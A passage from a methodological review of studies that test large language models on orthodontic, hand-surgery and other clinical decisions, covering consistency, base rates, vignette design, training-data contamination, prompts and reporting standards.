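| ChatGPT 5.4 | 94.0% | 89.8–96.9% |

Claude was the most accurate model but also the least consistent, with 93.0% consistency against 98.0% for ChatGPT. Repeating the same error counts as consistent, as it did for Mistral on the hand fractures, which explains what the researchers call a paradox. A model that gives one wrong answer in four runs on each of 14 items loses 7 points of consistency but less than 2 points of accuracy. Occasional errors are easier to catch than repeated ones because a second run will usually give a different answer.

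Most errors were on cases close to the line between normal and abnormal. In the treatment-need index, for example, upper front teeth that protrude by more than 6 mm put a patient in grade 4, but a protrusion of exactly 6 mm does not. A model that uses a slightly wrong limit will misgrade only patients near it. When the researchers added the rules to the prompt for a subset of 40 items, all three models answered every item correctly in all four runs.

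That fits the explanation, but 40 items is a small test for models that were already right 94 to 99% of the time. If the researchers drew the 40 at random, they should have expected only two or three errors from ChatGPT and perhaps none from Claude, even without the rules. A perfect score on 40 items is also compatible with an error rate of up to about 9%. Supplying the rules takes little effort and very likely helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

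#### The same skill from photographs

Accuracy was much lower in an earlier study that used pictures. In *Diagnostic accuracy of generative large language artificial intelligence models*, Wafaie, Basyouni and colleagues (2025) tested three models on 120 photographs of the biting surfaces of the teeth. Two orthodontists had sorted the photographs into mild, moderate and severe crowding, 40 of each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 50% of the images correctly, ChatGPT-4o mini 44% and Copilot 34%, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

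Copilot identified the correct dental arch (upper or lower) in 72% of the images, compared with 99% for both ChatGPT-4o mini and Claude and 50% expected from guessing. When the researchers resubmitted some of the images a week later, ChatGPT-4o mini and Copilot improved, but Claude misclassified many of them.

*Accuracy of artificial intelligence-based detection of dental crowding and spacing* describes the three systems as having high specificity and low sensitivity. With three equally large classes, specificity makes any system look better than it is, because even random guessing has a specificity of 67% and a sensitivity of 33% for each class.

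Written items test whether a model can calculate and classify crowding, while photographs also test whether it can measure the teeth and arch. For example, if a patient's teeth need 76 mm of space and the arch has 70 mm, a written item gives both numbers, or the widths of the individual teeth, and the model has to subtract, get 6 mm of crowding and look up the class. With a photograph, the model first has to find the points where neighbouring teeth touch, judge each tooth's width, estimate the length of the arch and allow for the angle and scale of the picture. Each estimate adds error before the model does any arithmetic.

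Finding the contact points seems to be the hardest of these steps, even for software built for the purpose. The group that ran the specificity comparison tested a specialised program on three-dimensional X-rays and concluded that this step limits the measurement more than outlining the teeth does. Between the two upper middle incisors, the program missed all 15 cases in which the teeth were out of line by 1 mm or more.

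Sorting dental crowding into classes makes small errors look larger. *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Predict Dental Crowding in Modern Orthodontic Practice* points out that a slight change in the estimate can move a patient near a boundary into a different class. If the line between mild and moderate is at 4 mm, overestimating by half a millimetre puts a patient with 3.8 mm of crowding in the wrong class but doesn't change the class of a patient with 2 mm.

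The two studies also used different models. ChatGPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and the preprint used much stronger ones from 2026, so the pictures don't explain the whole gap between 50% and 99%. Tests that gave the same models both kinds of material provide better evidence. The review of orthodontic education lists one from the 2024 Japanese dental licensing examination, in which four models scored between 79.9% and 92.2% on 204 text-only questions and between 45.6% and 67.8% on 149 questions with images.

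Newer models did not close the gap in 2025. *Assessment of AI-Driven Large Language Models for Orthodontic Aesthetic Scoring* had GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro grade the need for treatment from the appearance of the front teeth. The grades correlated with the reference, but the researchers judged the agreement too low for clinical use. The three reasoning models that did well on the written items have not been given the crowding test.

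### Treatment plans

*Effectiveness of AI-generated orthodontic treatment plans compared to expert orthodontist recommendations* (Tanaka, Gasparello and colleagues, 2025) compared plans for one patient, an eight-year-old girl. One of her upper front teeth had not come through, another bit behind the lower teeth, and her upper jaw was slightly narrow. On 2 February 2024 the team gave a written description of her case to ChatGPT-3.5, Bing Copilot and Google's Bard. They then showed 34 orthodontists the three AI plans and the plan of the orthodontist who had treated her.

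| Plan by | Mean agreement (0–100) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Treating orthodontist | 78.4 | 27.5 |
| Bing Copilot | 47.1 | 30.0 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 46.9 | 39.1 |
| Google Bard | 40.3 | 32.1 |

The raters were blinded, in that the questionnaire gave no hint of who had written which plan. Tanaka and colleagues conclude that orthodontists accept plans from human colleagues more readily. The scores more likely reflect the plans themselves than a prejudice against AI, because the raters could act on such a prejudice only if they recognised a chatbot's style.

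The plans differed in ways that would matter to the patient. Only the orthodontist and Bing included widening the upper jaw, and Bing did not specify an appliance. Bard recommended a Bionator, a removable appliance that holds the lower jaw forward. Tanaka and colleagues thought it could make this girl's profile and bite worse.

The comparison was uneven, however, because the orthodontist had examined and treated the girl, while the chat systems had only a paragraph of text. The ratings of ChatGPT's plan had a standard deviation of 39 on a scale from 0 to 100, which means that the orthodontists were deeply divided, with many ratings close to one end or the other. The 34 raters are enough to show that orthodontists preferred one plan for this girl, but a single case cannot show how the systems would do with other patients.

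#### Whether to remove teeth

Yin (2025), in *Decision Bias and Diagnostic Reasoning in ChatGPT-4o*, studied one decision, whether to extract teeth, in 30 patients. The correct answer was to extract in 15 cases and to keep all the teeth in the other 15. Yin prepared each case in four versions with different amounts of text, measurement and X-ray information, which gave 60 answers for each group of 15 cases.

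GPT-4o was right in 57 of 60 answers about patients who needed teeth removed. In all 60 answers about patients who should have kept their teeth, it recommended extraction, however much information it was given.

A single accuracy figure would hide this. Overall accuracy is the sensitivity multiplied by the share of extraction cases, plus the specificity multiplied by the share of non-extraction cases. With a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 0%, the result depends almost entirely on which patients the researcher happens to include:

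| Share of patients who need extractions | Accuracy of GPT-4o | Accuracy of always answering "extract" |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85.5% | 90% |
| 50% (Yin's cases) | 47.5% | 50% |
| 25% | 23.8% | 25% |

In every row, GPT-4o does slightly worse than a rule that uses no information about the patient, though it would have looked like a competent adviser on a set made up mostly of extraction cases. ChatGPT-4 leaned the same way on hand injuries but still told most of those patients apart.

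Giving GPT-4o more information improved its reasoning but did not significantly change the accuracy of its decisions. Four orthodontists scored the reasoning on seven factors, such as the slant of the front teeth, for up to 14 points in total. The average rose from 7.6 with the sparsest of the first three versions to 10.5 with the most complete one, but the more thorough reasoning still supported the same needless extraction.

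Yin then tried to correct the bias by changing the prompt. Asking the model to reason step by step, or supplying orthodontic knowledge, mainly improved its analysis. Adding worked examples significantly raised the number of correct non-extraction answers from 0 to 6 out of 15 (p = 0.031), but following the model's advice would still have meant removing healthy teeth from the other nine patients.

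Yin gives a confidence interval of 0 to 6% for the non-extraction cases, but the 60 answers came from only 15 patients. Counting each patient once widens the interval to 0 to about 22%. Even the upper end would be unacceptable for an irreversible treatment. Yin submitted the preprint to a journal, which stopped considering it in February 2026, and nobody seems to have repeated the test with a current model.

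#### Aligners or braces

Patients often ask chatbots to help them choose between clear aligners (removable plastic trays) and fixed braces, and the newest evidence on treatment advice concerns this choice. In *Patient-Facing AI Chatbot Treatment-Direction Advice in Orthodontic Health Communication*, Karaoğlan and Karaoğlan (2026) invented 40 cases, written as if by Turkish patients, and submitted each case once to each of four chat systems on 20 May 2026.

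Three orthodontists had judged the cases beforehand. They could choose aligners, braces, either of the two, an examination before any decision, or assessment by a specialist or surgeon. The majority view was the reference standard, and in 17 cases the majority chose an examination before any decision. Two other orthodontists classified the chatbots' answers and noted which were potentially misleading or clinically inappropriate.

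| | ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | Claude (Sonnet 5) | Copilot | Gemini (3.5 Flash) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the panel's majority (40 cases) | 33 | 27 | 17 | 15 |
| Matched when the panel was unanimous (17 cases) | 17 | 14 | 12 | 11 |
| Recommended aligners against the majority view | 4 | 7 | 12 | 22 |
| Missed the need for an examination or specialist (19 cases) | 2 | 6 | 17 | 16 |
| Misleading or inappropriate advice | 6 | 8 | 17 | 25 |

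Gemini recommended aligners in 29 of the 40 cases, while the panel preferred them in seven. It erred as GPT-4o did in the extraction test, by defaulting to one treatment. Copilot split its advice between aligners and braces and recommended an examination only once. All four systems matched the panel in all five mild cases.

The panel was unanimous in only 17 of the 40 cases, and the results depend on which answer counts as correct in the other 23. Karaoğlan and Karaoğlan repeated the analysis, counting the dissenting orthodontist's answer as correct in those cases. ChatGPT then matched the reference answer in 23 of the 40 cases, Claude and Copilot in 21 each and Gemini in 17, and the differences were no longer significant.

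This is a severe test because it assumes that the minority was right every time. Comparing the chatbots with all 120 individual judgements instead restored the original order, from 74% for ChatGPT to 39% for Gemini. The order is therefore more credible than the size of the gaps. Gemini's tendency towards aligners and Copilot's failure to ask for an examination are too pronounced to result from the scoring, at least for the versions available that day.

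#### Once the braces are on

After choosing an appliance, the orthodontist has to predict which way each wire, spring and elastic will move the teeth. *Orthodontic Biomechanical Reasoning with Multimodal Language Models* (2025) tested five models on this task in March and April 2025, using 56 photographs of patients in treatment and no other information about them. The prompt asked each model to describe the picture, interpret it, explain the forces at work, and give a confidence score from 0 to 1. Three orthodontists, who did not know which model had written which answer, scored each part from 1 to 5.

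GPT-o3 had the highest average score, 3.34 out of 5, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2.89), Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.63), GPT-4.0 (2.44) and Grok (1.94). The researchers also express these scores as percentages of 5, so 3.34 becomes 66.8%. That does not mean two thirds correct, because the lowest possible score is 1 and an answer with no merit would still get 20%. If 1 point counts as zero, GPT-o3 scored 58.5% and Grok 23.5%.

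Scores fell as the appliances became more complicated. The models mistook one attachment for another, got the direction of a force wrong or overlooked appliances on the back teeth. An error in the direction of a force is serious because acting on it would move the tooth the wrong way. The models' certainty figures matched the orthodontists' marks poorly, and some implausible answers came with high certainty, so a clinician could not have used the figures to decide which answers to check.

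## Which cases are used and what the system is told

The result of a comparison can depend as much on which cases the researchers choose and how they present them as on the system itself. In hand surgery, the clearest example is the study by Atkinson and Cuomo, who collected three separate decisions on each of 30 patients.

### Examined in the clinic or described on paper

All 30 patients came to a plastic surgery clinic in Melbourne between May and October 2023 with a fracture in the neck of the fifth metacarpal, the hand bone behind the little finger. People usually break it by punching something. Most of these fractures heal in a splint, but surgeons disagree about how to treat the ones that are badly bent or twisted.

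The clinic's consultant examined each patient, looked at the X-rays and chose the treatment the patient then had. Separately, one investigator read all the X-rays, collected the other findings from the notes, the surgeons and the hand therapists, and wrote a report on each patient. ChatGPT-4 Plus and a blinded panel of two other plastic surgeons, both co-authors of the study, received this report. The panel saw neither the patients nor the X-rays.

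The consultant operated on two patients. The panel advised surgery for those two and three others. ChatGPT also advised surgery for five patients, but not the same five.

The panel of two experienced surgeons, working from the same report as ChatGPT, also chose surgery five times, so the report may explain the gap between ChatGPT and the consultant. Without the panel, ChatGPT would have seemed too ready to operate. The consultant could watch the patient make a fist, see whether the little finger crossed its neighbour, and ask how much a flatter knuckle would matter. "Mild rotation" is harder to dismiss when read in a report. The report can't explain everything, because ChatGPT and the panel disagreed about some patients. For example, only ChatGPT advised surgery for a tiler seen 22 days after the injury, citing a slight rotation and the patient's job.

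The disagreements could also have arisen because the panel's surgeons operate more often than the consultant does, or by chance, since there were only three patients. Even if the consultant and the panel were equally inclined to operate, three disagreements would all be in the same direction a quarter of the time. A better test would have the same surgeons decide twice, once in the clinic and once some weeks later from the written report.

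Information parity means that the system and the clinicians compared with it receive the same facts about the patient. Without parity, a difference in advice reflects both the adviser and the information, and no later analysis can separate the two. ChatGPT received the same facts as the panel but not the same facts as the consultant. Tanaka and colleagues' comparison of treatment plans lacked parity in the same way.

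Giving the panel and ChatGPT the same information has drawbacks too. If the investigator had overlooked a fracture line running into the joint, the panel and ChatGPT would probably both have advised a splint, and their agreement would have looked like evidence that both were right. Surgeons who decide from a page of text are also not working as they normally do, so matching them is a lower standard than matching a surgeon in the clinic. It helps to have both comparisons, as this study does.

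### The rule that never operates

The consultant treated 28 of the 30 patients without surgery. Advising against surgery every time, with no information about the patients, would therefore match the consultant's decision in 28 cases.

| | Matches the consultant (30 patients) | Picks out the 2 patients who had surgery |
|---|---|---|
| "Never operate" | 28 (93%) | 0 |
| Expert panel | 27 (90%) | 2 |
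| ChatGPT-4 Plus | 23, 25 or 27 (77–90%) | 0, 1 or 2 |

ChatGPT's row has several values because Atkinson and Cuomo do not report how many of its five patients were among the consultant's two. Whatever the overlap, ChatGPT does worse than the rule, and so does the panel. This does not show that the rule makes better surgical decisions.

The rule "never operate" has high concordance because nearly all the patients belong in the non-surgical group. Always giving the most common answer produces a concordance equal to that answer's share of the cases, so a study should report that share next to the system's score. In Yin's extraction study the share was 50%, and GPT-4o scored below it. Agreement coefficients also show the rule's weakness. Cohen's kappa, for example, is 0 for "never operate" and 0.53 for the panel. The study comparing ChatGPT with the consultant and the panel reports an ICC of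 0.61 (confidence interval 0.28 to 0.80), but this covers all three together, so it does not show how well ChatGPT agreed with either the consultant or the panel.

Reporting sensitivity and specificity would help, but two operated patients are too few to estimate sensitivity. Even if an adviser identified both, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from 16% to 100%. At the clinic's rate of surgery, a team would need about 450 patients to collect 30 who had an operation. Most teams will instead add extra cases of the rarer kind, which is reasonable if they state the proportions and recalculate the results for the mix of patients a clinic sees.

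### What a vignette gives away

Someone has to describe the patient in text. When a specialist does this, the description reflects the specialist's judgement about which facts matter, and that judgement is a large part of the diagnosis.

*Comparative Analysis of Large Language Models in Emergency Plastic Surgery Decision-Making* (Borna, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues, 2024) prints one of its vignettes, about a 36-year-old woman who has had pain and weakness in her forearm for two hours, a day after injuring her hand. Stretching the muscles makes the pain worse, and the pressure inside the muscle compartment, measured with a needle, is 42 mmHg. Doctors measure that pressure when they already suspect compartment syndrome, in which swelling cuts off the muscle's blood supply, and many operate when it is above about 30 mmHg. Because the vignette includes the pressure reading, the system doesn't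 have to take the difficult step, which is to suspect the condition in a patient whose pulse is still normal.

To test how much the physical examination contributes, the team wrote 30 vignettes of plastic surgery emergencies, including hand injuries, burns and facial fractures. They gave each vignette to ChatGPT-4 and Gemini with and without the examination findings, and asked for the diagnosis and the management in separate sessions, which made 240 prompts. Three medical professionals agreed on a score from 1 to 3 for each answer, using a textbook of plastic surgery emergencies as the standard. The table shows how many answers got the top score.

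| | Without examination findings | With examination findings |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4, correct first diagnosis | 24 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Gemini, correct first diagnosis | 16 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| ChatGPT-4, management close to the textbook | 7 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| Gemini, management close to the textbook | 3 of 30 | 4 of 30 |

None of the differences between the two versions was statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that the examination matters little. A study of thirty cases can easily miss an improvement from 80% to 90%. The team also used a test for unrelated groups although both versions described the same patients, which usually makes a real difference harder to detect. The surgeon who designed the cases knew the diagnosis, so the histories probably pointed towards it before any findings were added. Without examination findings, the models' answers were often less precise.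 For example, ChatGPT identified a skull fracture but not which part of the skull was broken.

The scoring also hid differences in the management answers. Both versions of ChatGPT received the middle score for 22 of 30 management answers, and the team counted middle scores as accurate. Management accuracy therefore reached 97% for one version and 100% for the other, although only seven and eight plans, respectively, closely followed the textbook. A missing diagnosis received the same lowest score as a wrong one. Gemini often declined to commit to a diagnosis without an examination, which may be the right response in an emergency.

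#### When the system has to ask

Researchers can also measure how much a vignette helps the system by hiding its contents and making the system ask for them. Sangwon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation*, did this with 218 written diagnostic questions for neurosurgeons. GPT-4o had to name the diagnosis without a list of options. It was right 78.4% of the time when it received the whole vignette, and 30.3% when it had to question a simulated patient, played by another copy of GPT-4o. Much of that drop was unavoidable, because patients can't report their own scan results. When GPT-4o could also request examination and test results, its accuracy rose to 61.8%.

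The remaining gap of about 17 points is the better estimate of how much GPT-4o gained from being given the vignette. The same facts were available in both conditions, but in the conversation GPT-4o had to know what to ask for. The estimate depends on how well a language model played the patient, and GPT-4o also graded the answers. Still, ten neurosurgery residents using the same interface on a small selection of the cases got 70% right without answer options, against 28% for GPT-4o, so it was possible to ask the right questions.

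The drop also appears with real patients. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) used the records of 2,400 people who came to an emergency department with abdominal pain. Three models built on Llama 2, an open model from 2023, were 11 to 13 percentage points less accurate at diagnosis when they had to request the findings themselves.

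Newer models have a related weakness. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) revealed 29 cases in stages to 21 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The models did best on the final diagnosis, after they had been given the examination findings and laboratory results. They did worst on listing the possible diagnoses at the start, where many failed more than 80% of the questions. That failure rate exaggerates the contrast because it counts any answer that was not fully correct, even a list that missed one option. In the team's accuracy scores, which gave partial credit for incomplete lists, the two stages were about 21 points apart. The team also left the models' optional reasoning settings off. Even so, giving a model a complete case and asking only for the diagnosis probably tests the easiest stage.

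Describing X-ray findings in words gives the system an especially large amount of help. In the Melbourne study, a fracture that ran into the joint made surgery more likely, and ChatGPT received this information in the investigator's report. None of the five models that Güler and colleagues tested on wrist X-rays could judge joint involvement reliably from the image.

Researchers can make a vignette reveal less about the diagnosis by leaving out test results that only someone who suspected it would have ordered, keeping some irrelevant findings, and using the patient's own words for the complaint. They can also change who writes it. Atkinson and Cuomo note that a surgeon and a triage nurse might supply quite different information about the same patient, and a nurse's note is closer to what a system would receive if a clinic used it before the specialist's visit.

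### Invented, real, typical and disputed cases

Invented cases let researchers change one fact at a time, as Kotzur and colleagues did when they put numbness in the wrong fingers, and send the text to a commercial chat system without exposing a patient's information. The drawbacks are that the writer decides how hard the case is, and that invented patients tend to have textbook symptoms.

Real patient records contain the gaps and contradictions found in practice, but privacy rules limit where researchers can send them. Hager and colleagues could not test GPT-4 because the terms of their hospital database forbade sending the data to outside companies. Such rules are one reason tests on real records sometimes use weaker models than tests on invented cases.

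*Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* points out that a random sample of real patients may leave out rare but dangerous conditions while including many similar common ones. Thirty consecutive patients in a hand clinic would probably not include one with an infected tendon sheath, although a patient can lose the use of the finger if that diagnosis is missed. A team that cares about such errors has to add these cases deliberately and report them separately.

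The difficulty of the cases matters as much as their origin. Cases that every system gets right cannot show which system is better. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested a main group of twelve models on 3,076 medical questions, and all twelve got the same 47% right. In the aligner study by Karaoğlan and Karaoğlan, all four chat systems matched the panel on the five mild cases. Disputed cases do separate the systems, but the ranking then depends on whose judgement counts as correct. Researchers therefore need both easy and disputed cases, with a separate score for each.

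### Cases the model may have seen in training

A model may also do well on a case because the case was in its training text. The risk is greatest with published material, such as examinations, textbook cases, the Radiopaedia fractures in two of the hand-surgery tests, and the cases that Rao and colleagues took from the online MSD Manual. The companies do not fully disclose their training text, so researchers have to look for indirect signs that a case was included.

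Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only the answer options of an examination question and asked it to write the question. The strongest models rebuilt about a quarter of the questions, and the weakest rebuilt 9%. On average, the models scored 7.4 points higher on the questions they could rebuild. They may have memorized those questions, but a strong model can sometimes infer a question from distinctive options, and easy questions may be easier to rebuild. Even if memorization caused the whole difference, it would add only about two points to the overall score of a model that rebuilt a quarter of the questions. The true effect of memorization could be larger, because a model may remember an answer without being able to reproduce the question. Removing the answer options had a far greater effect, cutting average accuracy from 82.3% to 50.9%.

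Another check is to test a model on cases published after its training ended, since it cannot have trained on them. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on 2,756 cases from online medical communities, and 84% of the models scored lower on cases that appeared after their training data ended. The earlier cases may have been in the training text, but changes in medical guidelines or a run of harder cases could also explain the drop.

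The check doesn't work when all the cases were published before the models' training ended. This is true of the 67 cases in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Clinical Audiology (AUDIOLOGYBENCH)*, which come from books published between 2020 and 2023. The researchers argue that overlap with the training data distorts comparisons between models less than it distorts the scores themselves. That holds only if the models memorized similar amounts, and the range from 9% to a quarter in the rebuilding test suggests that they may not have.

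Writing new cases is the safest way to avoid testing a model on cases from its training data. *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* used 500 cases written from scratch for this reason. Atkinson and Cuomo avoided the problem unintentionally, because they wrote their reports from the clinic's own patients. Once new cases are published, however, they can be used to train later models, but readers cannot judge cases they have not seen. A workable compromise is to publish some of the vignettes and keep the rest for later tests.

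### How often researchers use real patients

The figure usually cited in this literature for the share of studies using real patient data is 5%. It comes from *A Systematic Review of Testing and Evaluation of Healthcare Applications*, in which Bedi, Liu and colleagues sorted 519 studies published between January 2022 and February 2024. JAMA later published the review as *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models*. The largest group of studies, 44.5%, tested medical knowledge, for example with licensing examination questions.

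A newer and much larger count is higher. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, found 4,609 peer-reviewed studies published up to September 2025:

| Material | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated scenarios | 1,857 | 40% |
| Examination-style tasks | 1,704 | 37% |
| Real patient data | 1,048 | 23% |

Only 19 of the 1,048 were prospective randomised trials, and at least a quarter of all the studies had samples smaller than 30. The rise from 5% to 23% probably overstates the change. Bedi's team included preprints and sorted the studies by hand, while Chen's team excluded preprints and used a language model to help sort them, and the two teams may have defined real data differently.

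Reviews of single specialties give similar shares to Chen's. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, 45 of 187 studies (24%) used real patient data, and another 48 gave too little detail to tell. Closer to hand surgery, *Applications of natural language processing and large language models in sports injury* counts six studies that used real text and 17 that used questions or cases the researchers constructed. At least one of the six drew on news and social media.

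"Real patient data" also covers very different inputs. The Melbourne study used 30 real patients, all treated by the consultant, but ChatGPT received a tidy report that an investigator had written after reading the X-rays.

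## Specifying the system, the prompt and the number of runs

After choosing the cases, a team has to specify the system it is testing. The name "ChatGPT" is not specific enough, because OpenAI can change the model, the hidden instructions and the tools behind the product without changing its name. More precise labels can be ambiguous too. Park, Suh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports* that a web page labelled GPT-4o could have been running OpenAI's May, August or November 2024 version.

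Even careful teams can misreport which models they tested or when. Lisboa, Braido and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of five free large language models in dental trauma*, put 60 true-or-false statements about injured teeth to five free chat systems every day for 30 days. They created new accounts, cleared the browser and opened a fresh conversation each time. They date the tests to February and March 2025 but list Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4, which Google and Meta released in April 2025, so either the dates or the model names must be wrong.

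### What to fix and write down

Researchers usually reach a commercial model through the company's web page or a programming interface (API), which lets their own program send the questions. On the web page, the company may add hidden instructions, and the system may draw on earlier conversations with the same user. The Swiss team put its three hand-surgery cases to ChatGPT-4o in one conversation, so the first two cases may have affected the answer to the third.

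The API gives the researcher more control over the settings and handles each question separately unless the researcher attaches earlier exchanges. Park and colleagues consider it better for stand-alone cases. The web page is better for studying the advice patients get at home, because that is what they use.

Park and colleagues update MI-CLEAR-LLM, a checklist of what researchers should at least report when they measure an LLM's accuracy in health care. It covers which model they used, how they accessed it, what input they gave it, whether they adapted it, how they developed and submitted the prompt, how they handled randomness, and whether the test cases were independent of the data used to train the model or tune the prompt. Ko, Heo and colleagues (2025), in *Adherence of Studies on Large Language Models for Medical Applications*, checked 159 studies against the shorter first version. The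 last column below gives the share of studies that reported each item.

| What to record | Why it matters | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | One name can cover several models | 97% |
| Date of the queries | Companies update products without notice | 51% |
| Web page or API | The web page can add instructions and memory | 53% |
| Web search | The answer may come from a page found that day | 6% |
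| Reasoning setting | Some models can work through a problem before answering | not counted |
| Temperature | It controls how random the answers are | not counted separately |
| Hidden or custom instructions | They can change the content and tone of the advice | not counted |
| Fresh or continued conversation | Earlier cases can affect later answers | 34% |
| Exact prompt | Small changes in wording can change the answer | 49% |
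| Number of runs and how the team combined them | One set of answers can produce several scores | 15% |

Ko and colleagues' figure of 97% for the model version is hard to reconcile with the review by Huo and colleagues, in which almost no study identified the version. Ko and colleagues probably accepted a label such as "GPT-4", which covers several models.

A good record of the system can be short. *Bloom's taxonomy-based comparison of artificial intelligence and dental students in restorative dentistry* reports the model label shown on screen and the use of the free tier through the web page, without plugins, uploaded files or custom instructions. The researchers left web search at its default setting, so readers still cannot tell whether a given answer relied on a search.

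The checklist covers reporting only. A team could tick every item after submitting each case once with a badly written prompt.

### How much the prompt changes the result

In *Large Language Models for Endodontic Symptom Assessment and Treatment Planning*, Seo, Cheong and colleagues (2026) compared prompts using 100 real cases from the records of a Korean dental hospital. The patients had disease of the pulp (the soft tissue inside teeth) or of the tissue around the root tip. The team submitted each case to ChatGPT 4.0, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Bing and the Korean system Clova X in four versions, combining Korean or English with the role of a doctor or a patient. They ran each version once, between 30 November and 7 December 2024, with default settings. A diagnosis scored 2 points if it matched the specialist's, 1 if it was imprecise but in the right disease category, and 0 if it was wrong.

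The highest average score was 0.98, for ChatGPT with the Korean doctor prompt, and the lowest was 0.23, for Clova X with the English patient prompt. Clova X scored 0.68 with the Korean doctor prompt, so its score differed by 0.45 points between the two prompts. That is more than the 0.30 points between the best and worst systems with the Korean doctor prompt. On the same cases, senior dental students averaged 0.90 and dental specialists 1.10, so Clova X looked somewhat weaker than a student with the Korean doctor prompt and much weaker with the English patient prompt.

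It is less clear which part of the prompt made the difference. The doctor prompts included examination findings and written X-ray findings, while the patient prompts had only the symptoms, so, as Seo and colleagues acknowledge, the effect of the role is mixed with the effect of the information. A cleaner design would give both roles the same findings and add a symptoms-only version of each. The English prompts were translated with Google Translate and checked by an expert, but they kept some unusual terms, such as "per (+)" for a tooth that hurts when tapped.

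Changing a single word in a prompt can also change the answers. Park and colleagues cite a radiology study in which asking a model to "calculate" a liver category rather than "determine" it produced substantially different answers. A team that tries many wordings on its test cases and keeps the best one will overestimate the system's accuracy. The team should develop the prompt on separate cases and report the versions it abandoned.

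#### Telling the model that it is a surgeon

Many researchers give the model a role. Pressman and colleagues began every prompt by introducing the user as a hand surgeon and telling the model, "You are my colleague and I am discussing a case with you." They did not test the vignettes without this opening, so its effect on the models' advice is unknown.

Results in other fields are mixed. In the dental trauma study, Lisboa and colleagues also submitted every statement with the instruction "Answer as a dentist, following the most recent IADT guidelines" (International Association of Dental Traumatology). This changed accuracy by no more than about a point for any of the five systems. In *Prompting Science Report 4*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) found that expert roles did not reliably improve accuracy on difficult academic questions, while roles such as a layperson or a young child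 often reduced it.

*The Persona Paradox* (2026) tested medical roles on clinical tasks and found larger effects. Casting the model as an emergency doctor or nurse raised accuracy by about 20 points in emergency cases, but medical roles lowered it by about 10 points in primary care. This may be because the role changes how urgent the model rates a case. If so, casting a model as a hand surgeon could make it more likely to recommend surgery for borderline patients. The hand-surgery comparisons did not test this, although it would only take running the same vignettes with and without the role and counting the recommendations for surgery.

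#### Supplying the rules

Including a classification table in the prompt gives the model facts that assigning it a role, such as "hand surgeon", does not. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Accurate AO Fracture Classification* (2025), models read written CT reports and assigned codes from the AO system, an international classification of fractures. The two best systems were right about 74% of the time overall. Accuracy was 80–93% for the thigh bone but only 8–39% for the hand. The low accuracy for the hand may reflect a shortage of text that assigns AO codes to hand fractures. The researchers suggest that hand fractures themselves are rarer, but in practice they are among the most common fractures.

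If a model lacks the rules, the prompt can supply them, which seemed to help in the orthodontic preprint. But the rules help only if the system also has the facts they refer to. Without information on whether a fracture runs into the joint, for example, a model can still choose the wrong class.

Supplying the rules also changes what the study measures, because the system then has to apply the rules but not recall them. A clinic could easily build the rules into its prompt, so supplying them is closer to clinical practice, but a patient typing a question at home would not include them. Reporting results with and without the rules takes little extra work.

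### Variation between runs

The temperature setting controls how closely a model keeps to the most likely next word. Suppose that for a borderline patient, a model at temperature 1 recommends extraction with 60% probability and keeping the teeth with 40%, and that a single word decides between them. At temperature 0.5 the model squares and rescales these probabilities, which raises extraction to 69%. At temperature 0 it always recommends extraction, so the answers no longer show how close the decision was.

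Researchers disagree about whether to test at temperature 0. *GYROval* (2026) reports Miller's warning that lowering the temperature can bias the estimate or simply move the variation elsewhere. In Miller's true-or-false example, going from temperature 1 to 0 tripled the variance of the estimate. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, uses temperature 0 because the remaining variation affects only the few items where the model is almost evenly split between answers. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), lower temperatures made answers more consistent but not clearly more accurate. For advice to patients, testing at the default temperature is more realistic, provided the team repeats every case.

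Repeated runs are necessary even at temperature 0. GYROval describes an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts because of how servers process requests in batches. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that some models, including GPT-5, do not let users set the temperature.

#### One set of answers, several scores

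Consistency is the share of cases in which every run gives the same answer, right or wrong. It is easy to confuse with accuracy over all runs, which is the share of cases in which every run gives the right answer.

Take 100 yes-or-no cases and a system that is always right on 90 of them and right half the time on the other 10. Its mean accuracy is 90 + 5 = 95%. The chance of being right four times in a row on an uncertain case is ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or one in 16, so the system is right in all four runs on only 90 + 10/16, or about 90.6%, of the cases. A second system that is always right on 95 cases and always wrong on five has the same mean accuracy but behaves differently:

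| | Ten uncertain cases | Five fixed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Right in all four runs | 90.6% | 95% |
| Right in at least one of four runs | 99.4% | 95% |
| Consistency over four runs | 91.3% | 100% |

These figures have to be reported with the number of runs, because the first system's accuracy over all runs falls towards 90% as runs are added. A single run would usually score between 92% and 98%.

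Multiple-choice answers are easy to compare, but two treatment plans can differ in every sentence and still recommend the same operation. A team therefore has to extract the decision from each plan and compare the decisions. Individual answers can also change while the overall score stays almost the same. In the test of GPT-5 on software specifications, the success rate stayed close to 96% in all three runs, but the number of valid results changed for 10 of the 43 items.

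#### Where the 84.3% comes from

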